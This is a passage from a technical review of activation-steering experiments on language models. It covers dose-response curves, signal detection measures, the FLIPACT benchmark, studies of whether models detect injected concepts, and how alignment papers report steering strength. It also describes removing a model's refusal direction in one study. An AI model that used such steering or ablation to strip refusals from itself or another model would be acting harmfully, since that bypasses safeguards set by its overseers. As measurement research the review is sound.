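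Jeong marks three points on the dose-response curves of small models: the flip, where the output changes to the target emotion; the best dose; and the collapse. The clearest flip was in GPT-2, the smallest model, when Jeong steered an aggressive text towards calm. Between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, an independent classifier's probability for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041, and its probability for joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. These strengths are fractions of the activation length, but they are not comparable with doses at a single layer because Jeong added the vector at every layer. Across GPT-2's 12 layers, a strength of 0.02 could add up to something like 0.24.

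The collapse differed between models. As steering strength increased from 0.005 to 0.05, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.8 to 52.1 and its text stayed coherent. Over the same range, the perplexity of the base version of Llama-3.2 3B rose from 14.9 to 1,870 and its text became incoherent. Qwen2.5 1.5B began to insert Chinese words at 0.03. Because the sweep tested only five strengths, we can only place the start of each side effect between two neighbouring strengths.

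Jeong recommends 0.005 as a safe starting strength for all the models. This is a sensible place to begin a search, but the perplexity comparison uses 0.005 as its baseline, so it can't detect any damage that steering already causes at that strength.

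## Separating the steered behaviour from a general change in answering

A steering vector can have a clear threshold and a wide working range and still not produce the behaviour it is named for. Suppose an experimenter wants a vector that makes a model better at finding bugs in programs. At each dose, they show the model 100 programs that contain a bug, ask "Is there a bug in this program?" and count the yeses. The yes rate may follow a clean S-shaped curve, but so might the yes rate from a vector that makes the model say yes to everything. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish the two vectors, so the experimenter also needs to test programs without bugs.

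Psychophysicists face this problem with human observers. A listener who starts reporting more faint tones may be hearing better, or may just be more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well an observer tells two cases apart) from the criterion (how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes).

### Calculating d′ and c

A hit is a "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and a false alarm is a "yes" when the correct answer is no. The theory assumes that the evidence on each trial varies along a bell curve. The curve for trials with a bug sits higher than the curve for trials without one, and both have the same width. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. If H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate, then

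d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations of the bell curve, so z(31%) is about −0.5, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two bell curves and is zero if the observer can't tell the cases apart. The criterion c is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to say yes.

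In an invented example, steering raises the hit rate from 69% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from 31% to 50%. d′ stays at 1.0 (0.5 − (−0.5) before steering and 1.0 − 0 after), while c falls from 0 to −½(1.0 + 0) = −0.5. The model identifies more of the buggy programs but is no better at telling them from sound ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy falls from 69% to 67%.

A change in the criterion (c) alone can produce a full psychometric function. In this invented example, sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.0 while c falls by 0.5 with each step in dose.

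| Normalised dose | Criterion c | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 16% | 2% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.08 | −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.10 | −1.0 | 93% | 69% | 62% |

An experimenter who recorded only the hits would report a threshold of 0.04 for finding bugs.

The criterion can be estimated more precisely than the sensitivity. When hits and false alarms come from separate trials, the standard error of c is exactly half that of d′. With 100 programs of each kind at each dose, the 95% interval for the change between doses 0.06 and 0.08 is about ±0.26 for c and ±0.53 for d′. The experiment would detect the shift in c but could easily miss a one-third loss of sensitivity. A claim that sensitivity did not change therefore needs an interval for the change in d′, as with side effects.

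The same analysis works for behaviours other than saying yes. For a refusal vector, a hit is refusing a harmful request and a false alarm is refusing a harmless one.

### FLIPACT

The zero point of c is the midpoint between the two kinds of example in a particular test, so values of c from different tests don't share a scale. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test called FLIPACT to provide one. It has 1,880 questions, each describing a situation and a tool and asking whether using the tool is a wise choice. The state of the situation is a whole number v, with the goal at 0, and the tool changes the state by t. The evidence for "yes" is how much closer the tool brings the state to the goal:

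ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

The correct answer is yes if ΔU is above zero. The questions include sets of four like this one:

| | Humidifier (t = +2) | Industrial dehumidifier (t = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (v = −2) | +2, yes | −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room (v = +3) | −2, no | +3, yes |

Each tool is the right choice in one room and the wrong choice in the other, so a model can't choose correctly just by knowing what a tool such as a humidifier does. Language models judged each tool's direction and strength, and the rule computed every answer from those judgements.

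Dong and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each model's yes rate, with evidence on the horizontal axis instead of dose:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion τ is the evidence score at which the curve crosses 50%, and a positive τ means that the model says yes less often than the rule warrants. The study tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, 39 of them with reasoning switched off. A criterion counted as estimable if a was at least 0.15 and the standard error of τ was at most 2, and as well determined if τ also lay between −3 and 3, the range of the evidence scores. Of the 39 models with reasoning switched off, 27 had an estimable criterion and 21 had one that was also well determined. Steering studies could use similar rules, because even a nearly flat curve can have a crossing point, but that point means very little.

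Of the 21 well-determined criteria, 18 were positive. In 9 of the 21 models, however, the yes rate did not reach 50% at any evidence score, so τ for those models is only the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign and rank order of τ.

The median yes rates also show that the response is closer to a step than to a gradual S.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
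|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median yes rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The models respond to whether a tool helps or harms but hardly at all to how much. At a score of 0, the tool overshoots and leaves the state no better, as when someone who is slightly hot takes an ice bath. Models approve of this about as often as they approve of helpful actions. The fitted formula has no lapse rate, so a low upper plateau raises τ, just as fixing λ at zero does. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this formula, because d′ and c/d′, calculated directly from hits and false alarms, give almost the same model rankings.

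Sensitivity behaves like a general ability. It rises from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion version, and it correlates at about 0.7 with d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The criterion doesn't carry over to those benchmarks as sensitivity does. Its correlation with c is close to zero on two of them and weak on a third, and the correlation on the fourth depends on three models. The criterion also differs between two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, at +2.18 in one and −1.10 in the other.

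Some of the models' apparent caution is a preference for the word "no". To measure this, Dong and colleagues also asked questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model approves of the action. The true reluctance to act is half the sum of τ, the criterion for approving under the original wording, and τ′, the criterion under the opposite wording. The preference for "no" is half their difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, τ is 3.07 and τ′ is about −3.41, so the reluctance is −0.17 and the preference for "no" is 3.24. This preference accounted for almost all of the caution in four of the 16 models tested this way, while the other twelve remained conservative without it.

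### Steering the decision to call a tool

Dong and colleagues next steered five models on When2Call, a benchmark in which a model chooses between calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying it can't answer, and answering directly. For each model, they fitted a direction to its yes and no answers on FLIPACT and added it while the model handled 600 When2Call requests, half of which needed a tool call.

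| Model | Tool-call rate | Criterion c | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 50% | 0.10 → 0.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% → 29% | 0.78 → 0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% → 55% | 0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 |

In Qwen3-8B, steering added 7 correct tool calls and 20 wrong ones. The published counts give a d′ of 1.41 before steering and 1.32 after, so sensitivity changed little while the criterion shifted towards calling tools. The model already called tools too readily before steering, and steering made this worse.

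Sensitivity was less stable in two of the other models, Mistral and Phi-4. Mistral's criterion ended closer to zero, which should have raised its accuracy if d′ had stayed the same, and Phi-4's criterion barely moved. Both models lost accuracy, which implies that d′ fell. The method allowed this because Dong and colleagues considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its unsteered value, then chose the one with the lowest criterion for each model. Because this rule required sensitivity to stay roughly stable under steering, that stability is not a finding.

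Their finding of no significant change in sensitivity comes from a second experiment. They trained four models to reproduce their own steered answers, then tested them without the vector. On new FLIPACT questions, τ fell by between 1.0 and 4.4. The slope a did not change significantly in any model, but only two models had intervals narrow enough to rule out a change larger than 0.12. A better test used the probabilities of the answers to measure how well each model ranked warranted actions above unwarranted ones, regardless of its cutoff. On five other benchmarks, this score stayed within 0.02 of its original value for all four models.

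Accuracy rose by up to six points on benchmarks where a model had been too cautious. Where a model had been too ready to act, accuracy mostly fell by up to four points or hardly changed, but Mistral lost almost ten points on one benchmark. Steering the five original models towards acting also lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers used 50 labelled examples to choose the direction and strength for each benchmark, only one combination got worse. A vector has only moved the criterion if it does no more than a constant added to the logit of the answer token, and adding such a constant worked as well as steering in 19 of the 20 combinations where this was possible.

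### Asking a model whether it detects an injected concept

The same problem affects other experiments that, like Lederman and Mahowald's, ask language models whether they detect an injected thought. Lindsey (2026) introduced this design in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told Claude models that a thought might be injected, and used concepts such as "dust" and "poetry". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

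Signal detection theory can't by itself separate detection from a general shift towards "yes" in this case, because the steered trials are exactly the trials on which "yes" is correct. A vector that makes the model say yes to everything would raise only the hit rate, and d′ would rise as if the model had detected something. In the bug example, the experimenter steers the model on both kinds of program, so a general shift towards "yes" raises hits and false alarms together.

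Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is plainly no, and the rate of yes answers did not increase. At a suitable strength, subtracting a concept vector also led to detection about as often as adding it. If the vector only pushed the model towards "yes", subtracting it would push the model towards "no".

A smaller model gave the opposite result. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 40 combinations of layer and strength. In the best combination, detection looked 97.3% accurate after adjustment for the model's usual preference for "no". But injection in that combination raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across all 40 combinations, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and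 their average difference was −0.01, so the general shift towards "yes" explained all of the apparent detection. Since the log-odds started at −3.96, even the largest average shift left the model favouring "no".

A similar comparison in models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters also found no detection beyond the general shift. In the largest model, injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.55 on factual questions but only 0.72 on the detection question.

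In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a larger shift on the detection question in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected the concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before asking the question. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

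Their control questions whose answer is plainly no moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this could miss a general push towards "yes". The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds, and the same shift would move a question that starts at 0.001% to only 0.08%. Lindsey's controls have the same weakness, because they count sampled answers. Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are more informative controls. If each of these starts near 50%, a shift of 4.4 would take it to about 99%, but on average they moved by at most 8 points. This rules out a uniform shift as the explanation for the rise to 39.9%.

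A different explanation is that injection has more effect on questions the model finds confusing. The probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 points on factual questions that many people get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?". In several prompting conditions, it changed more on these questions than on the detection question.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much the unsteered trials matter in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has had no assistant training, reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. The trained assistant detected some injections and had no false alarms in the standard setup. They also took pairs of concepts that the model usually detects and steered along the difference between them. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection for both the difference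 and its reverse, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

Removing the model's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues conclude that the model can detect injections better than it normally shows. But much of the gain could be a change in criterion. The rates after removal give a d′ of about 1.8, and d′ before removal would also have been about 1.8 if the true false-alarm rate was 0.1% rather than the observed 0%.

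Tasks without a yes-or-no answer avoid the problem. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, Llama 3.1 8B was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also picked the more strongly injected of two sentences up to 83% of the time. So the model had usable information about the injection, even though a general shift explained every yes it gave. These are the best results over many layers and strengths. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged only 16.8% on the ten-sentence task over all the settings tested.

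The results suggest that some larger models detect steering, and that their answers reflect more than a general shift towards saying yes. They also show that yes-or-no questions alone can't establish this in a small model. It is less clear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can notice that something is unusual without knowing which concept is involved. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel in which models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from matched changes to the text they read.

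### Controls for a dose-response curve

These results suggest four controls for any steering experiment:

- **Unsteered trials.** The zero dose in a fixed grid already provides these. If the question is whether the model detects steering, their yes rate is the false-alarm rate.
- **Opposite wordings.** Half the questions should count "yes" as the behaviour and half should count "no". A vector that only promotes the word "yes" then raises the rate on one half and lowers it on the other. In the distilled Qwen3-8B of Dong and colleagues, approval of the action rose by 30 points under the original wording and fell by 11 under the opposite ones. About 20 points of the change were therefore a preference for "yes", and only about 9 were a greater readiness to act.
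- **Unrelated questions.** The experimenter measures their log-odds at every dose and subtracts the shift from the shift on the main question. They should start at about the same log-odds as the main question, so that an equal push would be equally visible on both.
- **Random vectors of equal length.** These show whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Several are better than one, since a single random vector may have an unusual effect.

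In the When2Call steering experiment, the random-vector control changed the conclusions. Steering moved 11 of 16 models significantly towards acting. Only four of those 11 also responded steadily to dose, shifted at least three times as much as they did with any control vector, and kept at least half of the shift after the researchers removed related directions such as refusal.

Random vectors usually have much less effect than contrastive ones, such as difference-of-means vectors. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors, which are contrastive, worked best at strengths 2 and 4, a quarter to half of that length.

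Models appear to dampen small changes in most directions. In one experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, researchers rotated activations at an early layer and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Rotating along a contrastive direction, such as from English to Mandarin, had an effect at much smaller angles than rotating along a random one. In the Qwen model, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% after a rotation of about 20 degrees, equivalent to a perpendicular normalised dose of 0.36. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated texts. They are a stricter control than vectors of random numbers because they follow directions in which activations naturally vary.

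A random vector of equal length can therefore be too weak a control. In the distillation experiment, Dong and colleagues found that the steering vector changed the log-odds of "yes" 8 to 40 times as much as such random vectors did. They then lengthened eight random vectors, two per model, to try to match the steering vector's effect on the answers. Four reached about the same effect and left the criterion roughly where it was. The other four made the model give the same answer to every question before they reached a matching effect. An experimenter can use random vectors of equal length to test whether the direction matters, and random vectors of equal effect to test whether the steering vector does anything more specific than disturb the answers.

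## How published alignment studies report steering strength

The nine studies compared below appeared in 2025 and 2026. Each one tests a range of steering strengths and describes in some detail how it varies them. They are not a random sample, and because they all report results across a range, they probably treat steering strength more carefully than the field as a whole.

### The studies compared

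*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) steers 14 models along five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) steers personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tries to predict which vectors will work. *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the strength at which GPT-2 Small changes its preferred answer. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares adding a straight vector with moving the activation along a curve. The other four studies appeared in earlier sections.

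| Study | Dose unit | Doses | Trials per dose | Unsteered baseline | Summary of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | fraction of activation length | 7 | one computed score per questionnaire scale | subtracted from each score | slope of a straight line |
| Blas and colleagues | half the distance between two group averages | whole steps until fluency drops, then 10 | one short answer per test situation | measured; also sets the fluency limit | best score, and fit of a straight line |
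| Bhattarai and Alhanai | coefficient | several | average log-odds over half of each data set | drops out of the slope | slope of a straight line |
| Ismail and colleagues | coefficient | 41 by default | log-odds read directly | strength 0 in the sweep | strength where the preference flips |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | coefficient | 4 | usually 100 per concept | false-positive rate | rate at each strength |
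| Raval and colleagues | coefficient | several | probability read directly, or a judge's score | subtracted | largest change |
| Bigelow and colleagues | coefficient | 33 | 100 prompts per number of examples | strength 0 in the sweep | midpoint and steepness of a logistic curve |
| Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian | coefficient | 11 | usually 250 articles | strength 0 in the sweep | scores at each strength |
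| McKenzie and colleagues | coefficient, set for each feature | 10 | about 226 responses | 7,892 responses | strength where first attempts average 30 out of 100 |

For the first six, the next table shows how the main results deal with uncertainty, side effects, controls and the choice of settings.

| Study | Intervals | Side effects | Controls | Setting chosen on the data used for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
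| Yu and colleagues | none on slopes | accuracy on 2,000 MMLU questions | social-norm scenarios as a contrast when building vectors | layer yes, doses no |
| Blas and colleagues | none | fluency classifier that stops the sweep | prompting; effect on the other traits | layer and strength, but with a different judge |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | on correlations, not on slopes | none | layer and data-set effects removed statistically | no, every layer counts |
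| Ismail and colleagues | none | perplexity and change in next-token probabilities | random and perpendicular vectors | no best strength reported |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 95% on rates | incoherent answers count as "no" | trials without injection | layer and strength yes |
| Raval and colleagues | none | none | ordinary linear steering | strength yes |

In the remaining three studies, Bigelow and colleagues leave out strengths where the response reverses direction, McKenzie and colleagues set their strengths in a separate calibration run, and Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian score text quality across the sweep.

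*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has authors at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A study of "persona vectors" for character traits (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) also has an Anthropic author. Yu and colleagues follow that study in testing MMLU under steering, and Raval and colleagues follow it in choosing layers where the two groups of activations separate well. Blas and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that leading models rate traits about as well as people do.

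### The steerability score

The best-known summary of a steering curve is the steerability score of Tan, Chanin and colleagues from 2024. For each question, they take the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour against the answer that doesn't. They average these over a test set at each strength and fit a straight line. The score is the slope of that line:

steerability = Σ (αᵢ − ᾱ)(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) / Σ (αᵢ − ᾱ)²

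Here ℓᵢ is the average log-odds at strength αᵢ, and the bars mark averages over the strengths tested. A score of 2 means each extra unit of α adds 2 to the log-odds. The score uses every strength tested, and it is negative when increasing the strength makes the behaviour less likely. A model's existing tendency towards the behaviour doesn't raise the score, because a line's slope doesn't depend on its height.

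If the log-odds rise in a straight line, as Bigelow and colleagues assume, the range of strengths doesn't matter. But Xu and colleagues found that they bend and level off. Suppose, to invent a curve, that the log-odds climb from −3 to +3 along an S with its midpoint at α = 2:

ℓ(α) = −3 + 6 / (1 + e^(−3(α − 2)))

The table gives the score for four ranges, with a measurement every half unit.

| Strengths tested | Steerability score | R² of the line |
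|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.93 | 0.98 |
| 0 to 4 | 1.87 | 0.92 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The same vector in the same model scores 0.27 or 2.93 depending on which range of steering strengths the experimenter tested. None of the four scores equals the curve's steepest slope, which is 4.5. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both tested the same range in the same unit, and even then a vector with a high threshold will look weak.

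Bhattarai and Alhanai use the score as their main outcome in six models and 38 data sets. They wanted to know whether an experimenter can predict it from the activations alone, before doing any steering. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance among positive examples + variance among negative examples)

where each variance is a total over all the entries of the activation. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall, and at 0.69 to 0.82 within single models. They also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the concept. There the ratio tracked how closely the difference-of-means vector matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

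Part of the correlation in real models may come from the unit of steering strength. Bhattarai and Alhanai multiply α by the vector at its natural length, so a longer vector gives a larger dose per unit of α and produces a steeper slope. This length is also the numerator of the SNR. But length can't explain the whole correlation, because the average cosine similarity between the vector and individual example pairs, which ignores the vector's length, also correlated with steerability, at 0.63 to 0.82 within single models.

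So the ratio looks like a sensible screening test for vectors. Its link to useful steering is less certain, because the study measures only the two answers' logits, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a vector that separates well could still damage the model's writing.

### Moral-foundations slopes

Yu and colleagues also reduce each curve to a slope, but first check whether a line fits. They built a vector for each moral concern from about 200 one-sentence scenarios. They gave the steered model a standard questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5 and computed the expected rating from the probability of each rating. They tested every model at the same seven normalised strengths: 0, ±0.05, ±0.10 and ±0.20.

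A layer counted as valid if the line had a positive slope, an R² of at least 0.90 and a p-value of at most 0.05. The p-value condition is redundant, since an R² of 0.90 on seven points implies p below 0.002. Of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, 68 passed. The two that failed were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B.

This is better practice than fitting a line without checking that the response is linear. The study also gives doses in a comparable unit and plots the full curves for one model. But the check is weak because a combination passes if any one of the model's layers does. The response may therefore not be linear at a typical layer, even though 68 of the 70 combinations passed.

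An R² of 0.90 doesn't rule out an S-shaped curve either. For example, a hypothetical rating could follow a logistic curve from 1.07 at a dose of −0.20 to 4.93 at +0.20, covering almost the whole scale. A line fitted to this curve at the study's seven doses has an R² of 0.94. Its slope is about 11 rating points per unit of dose, while the curve's slope at a dose of zero is 20.

The measured responses were much smaller than that. The slope for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was 1.42, so a dose of 0.20 moved the rating by only about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Many smooth curves are nearly straight over such a small range, so the slope describes weak steering fairly well, but it can't be used to locate a threshold or predict the response at a dose of 0.5.

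The choice of layer also affects the reported slopes. Yu and colleagues chose the valid layer with the steepest slope per unit of α, then reported its slope per unit of normalised dose. They used α to choose the layer because activations are longer in later layers, which would make those layers look steeper on the normalised scale. For example, if one layer has activations of length 10 and a slope of 0.20 per unit of α, and a later one has length 40 and a slope of 0.10, their normalised slopes are 2 and 4. The study would choose the first layer and report the smaller normalised slope. It also used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and to report the result, which can inflate the slope.

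The side-effect test used doses up to ±0.40, twice the main range. Within the main range, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points on MMLU, and at ±0.40 the largest loss was 5.2 points. The test is uninformative for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B, because its score without steering was 26.45%, already close to the 25% expected from guessing, which left little room for a drop.

Yu and colleagues also steered four models with combinations of ten sparse-autoencoder features. These combinations gave steeper slopes than the ordinary vectors in 17 of 20 cases. But in the instruction-tuned Llama, they lowered MMLU scores by about 3.4 points at a dose of ±0.20, compared with at most 0.6 points for the ordinary vectors.

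### Tipping points

Ismail and colleagues use the term "tipping point" for the steering strength at which a model's preference flips. They steered GPT-2 Small towards reassuring replies, using questions with a reassuring option and a cold one. They varied the steering strength α from −10 to 10 and recorded the log-odds of the reassuring option against the cold one.

If the log-odds are b + aα, where α is the steering strength, the model's preference flips at α = −b/a. The flip point depends on the model's starting preference, b, as much as on the vector's effect, a. With a = 0.5, for example, the flip comes at α = 0.1 if b = −0.05 and at α = 4 if b = −2. Ismail and colleagues report a flip near α = 0, which suggests that the model had almost no preference before steering.

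"Tipping point" also suggests a sudden change, which a study can show only by reporting the slope. A zero crossing isn't enough, because a straight line crosses zero too. A switch in the top-ranked answer isn't enough either, because it happens all at once even if the new answer's probability has only risen from 49% to 51%.

Studies take their readings at different depths of the network. Ismail and colleagues read a middle layer with the logit lens, which converts activations directly into token scores. After an injection at the first layer, the effect was steep one layer later and largely gone by the last layer, so a flip at a middle layer may not change what the model writes. They also found that steering hardly changed the final next-token probabilities, and took this as a sign that the model stayed fluent. It could equally mean that steering had little effect on the output.

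A more basic problem is that in the examples they describe, the reassuring reply is always option A. The vector is the difference between activations after "A" and activations after "B", and the outcome is the log-odds of "A" against "B", so a vector that only promoted the letter A would produce the same curve. The random and perpendicular control vectors had flat curves, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because neither vector would be expected to favour a letter. Swapping the letters on half the questions would show whether the vector only promotes the letter. Bhattarai and Alhanai, for instance, assign the letters at random.

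### Reporting only the best setting

Many studies sweep a range of strengths and report the best result, which can look impressive by chance alone. Suppose steering does nothing, the true rate of the target behavior is 50%, and the experimenter runs 100 outputs at each of ten strengths. The best of the ten will average about 58%. If the experimenter also tries 32 layers, the best of the 320 settings will average about 64%. On new prompts, the selected setting will average 50%.

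Raval and colleagues report, for each method, the largest change across the strengths they tested. Their method maps activations into a space where curved paths become straight, shifts them in that space and maps them back. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the probability of answers that accept correction by 93.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary linear steering. In Llama 3.2 1B, linear steering had the larger effect, at 21 points compared with 17 for the curved method.

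These maxima are hard to compare because a coefficient of 5 in the transformed space is a different dose from a coefficient of 5 on a vector of length 1. Also, if the linear sweep in Phi stopped too early, its maximum would reflect the range tested rather than the method. Linear steering isn't weak in general in that model, since it raised humour ratings by 85 points out of 100. It would help to plot both methods against the average length of the change they make to the activation, and to report text quality at each method's best strength, which the main results leave out.

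A short sweep can miss the best dose, and Blas and colleagues designed their procedure to avoid this. They measure steering strength, α, in units of half the distance between the average activations of the two sets of examples. They increase α in whole steps and stop when the average fluency score drops below 95% of its unsteered value, when more than 5% of answers drop below 90% of that value, or when the answers repeat word for word for three steps. This stopping rule is similar to a side-effect onset with a stated tolerance. In one case the best α was 8, which is four times the full distance between the two averages.

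They then measured ten evenly spaced strengths between zero and the best one. A straight line fitted 48% of the 130 curves for the steered trait with an R² of at least 0.95, and 89% with an R² of at least 0.85. Blas and colleagues call this near-linear control. But the invented S-curve above has an R² of 0.92 between 0 and 4, so an R² of 0.85 is weak evidence for a line. Ending the range at the best strength also leaves out most of any decline.

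The researchers' main result is that steering beat an established prompting method in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. This contradicts an earlier study, plausibly because their sweep was longer. The comparison still gives steering an advantage, because the researchers picked the best layer and strength out of many for each model, trait and direction, while the prompt had no comparable search. They used a small classifier for the search and GPT-5.1 for the final scores, so the search could not exploit the final judge's quirks. But both stages appear to use the same test situations. Choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and testing on another, as Raj did, would remove the doubt this overlap creates.

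Comparing models at one fixed strength can also mislead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses strength 4 for most experiments on Gemma 3 27B because it gave the highest rate of detecting and naming injected concepts. After removing the model's refusal direction, the researchers used strength 2 because the altered model becomes incoherent at higher strengths. With both versions at strength 2, the altered model's detection rate is 53 points higher. But the ordinary model detects about 38% of injections at strength 4, so the gap between the two versions at their usual strengths is only about 26 points, or 18 after subtracting false positives. Much of the 53-point gain could therefore come from the detection curve shifting towards lower strengths. Checking this requires the whole curve for both versions, which the study also reports.

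### How this compares with psychophysics

Steering studies often have far more trials than a psychophysicist could collect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts. Unsteered baselines are common, and several studies now measure some kind of damage that steering does to the text.

The studies are weakest in how they report uncertainty. None of the first six in the table gives an uncertainty interval for a threshold or slope, although such intervals have been routine in psychophysics for decades. Most also test too few strengths to check a fitted curve. Four strengths, each double the last, are enough to show that an effect rises and falls, but a psychometric function has four parameters, so fitting it to four points leaves no degrees of freedom to test the fit. Few studies decide in advance which response level defines the threshold, so "threshold"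 can mean the first visible effect, the halfway point or the point where the response flips.

Some psychophysical standards don't suit steered models. The 6% cap on the lapse rate is meant for attentive people. Binomial errors don't apply when the experimenter reads a probability directly, because the uncertainty then comes from the choice of questions. Psychophysicists can also study a few observers in depth, but a steered model's threshold may differ between prompts or concepts. At the standard setting in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma's average detection rate of 38% describes few of the 500 concepts well. It never detected 63 of them and detected 55 at least 90% of the time.

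Even the baseline can depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as the trial number in the prompt. The model in that study had no false positives for trials 1 to 10, but "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

A search found no studies that run an up-down staircase on steering strength or fit a full psychometric function to steered outputs, with a threshold, slope, baseline rate and lapse rate and an interval for each. Such work may exist under other names, because researchers also call these curves sensitivity curves or α-sweeps. The closest methods are the bisection used by McKenzie and colleagues, the S-shaped fits by Pinto and by Bigelow and colleagues, and the logistic curve in FLIPACT, which has evidence instead of steering strength on its horizontal axis.

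*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also contains an S-shaped curve. The researchers injected blends of two average vectors, one for concepts the model usually misses and one for concepts it usually detects. They varied the position along the line through the two averages, not the steering strength, and detection crossed 50% slightly beyond the second average.

All the parts of a full psychometric measurement are therefore already in use, and the obstacle is more likely habit than difficulty.

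### A reporting checklist

A report on steering strength should give:

1. the normalised dose, with the layer, the token positions, and the lengths of the vector and the activations;
2. the stability of the vector across separate halves of the examples;
3. every dose tested, including zero, with the number of prompts and outputs at each;
4. counts of outputs with the behaviour, without it, and garbled;
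5. the threshold with its response level, the slope, the baseline and the ceiling, each with an interval that reflects differences between prompts;
6. the side-effect measure, its tolerance, and the onset with an interval;
7. results for control vectors and, where the answer is a word or letter, for swapped answers;
8. the judge's error rates at low and high doses;
9. how the experimenter chose the layer and strength, and the result on new prompts.

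Here is an invented result that covers these points:

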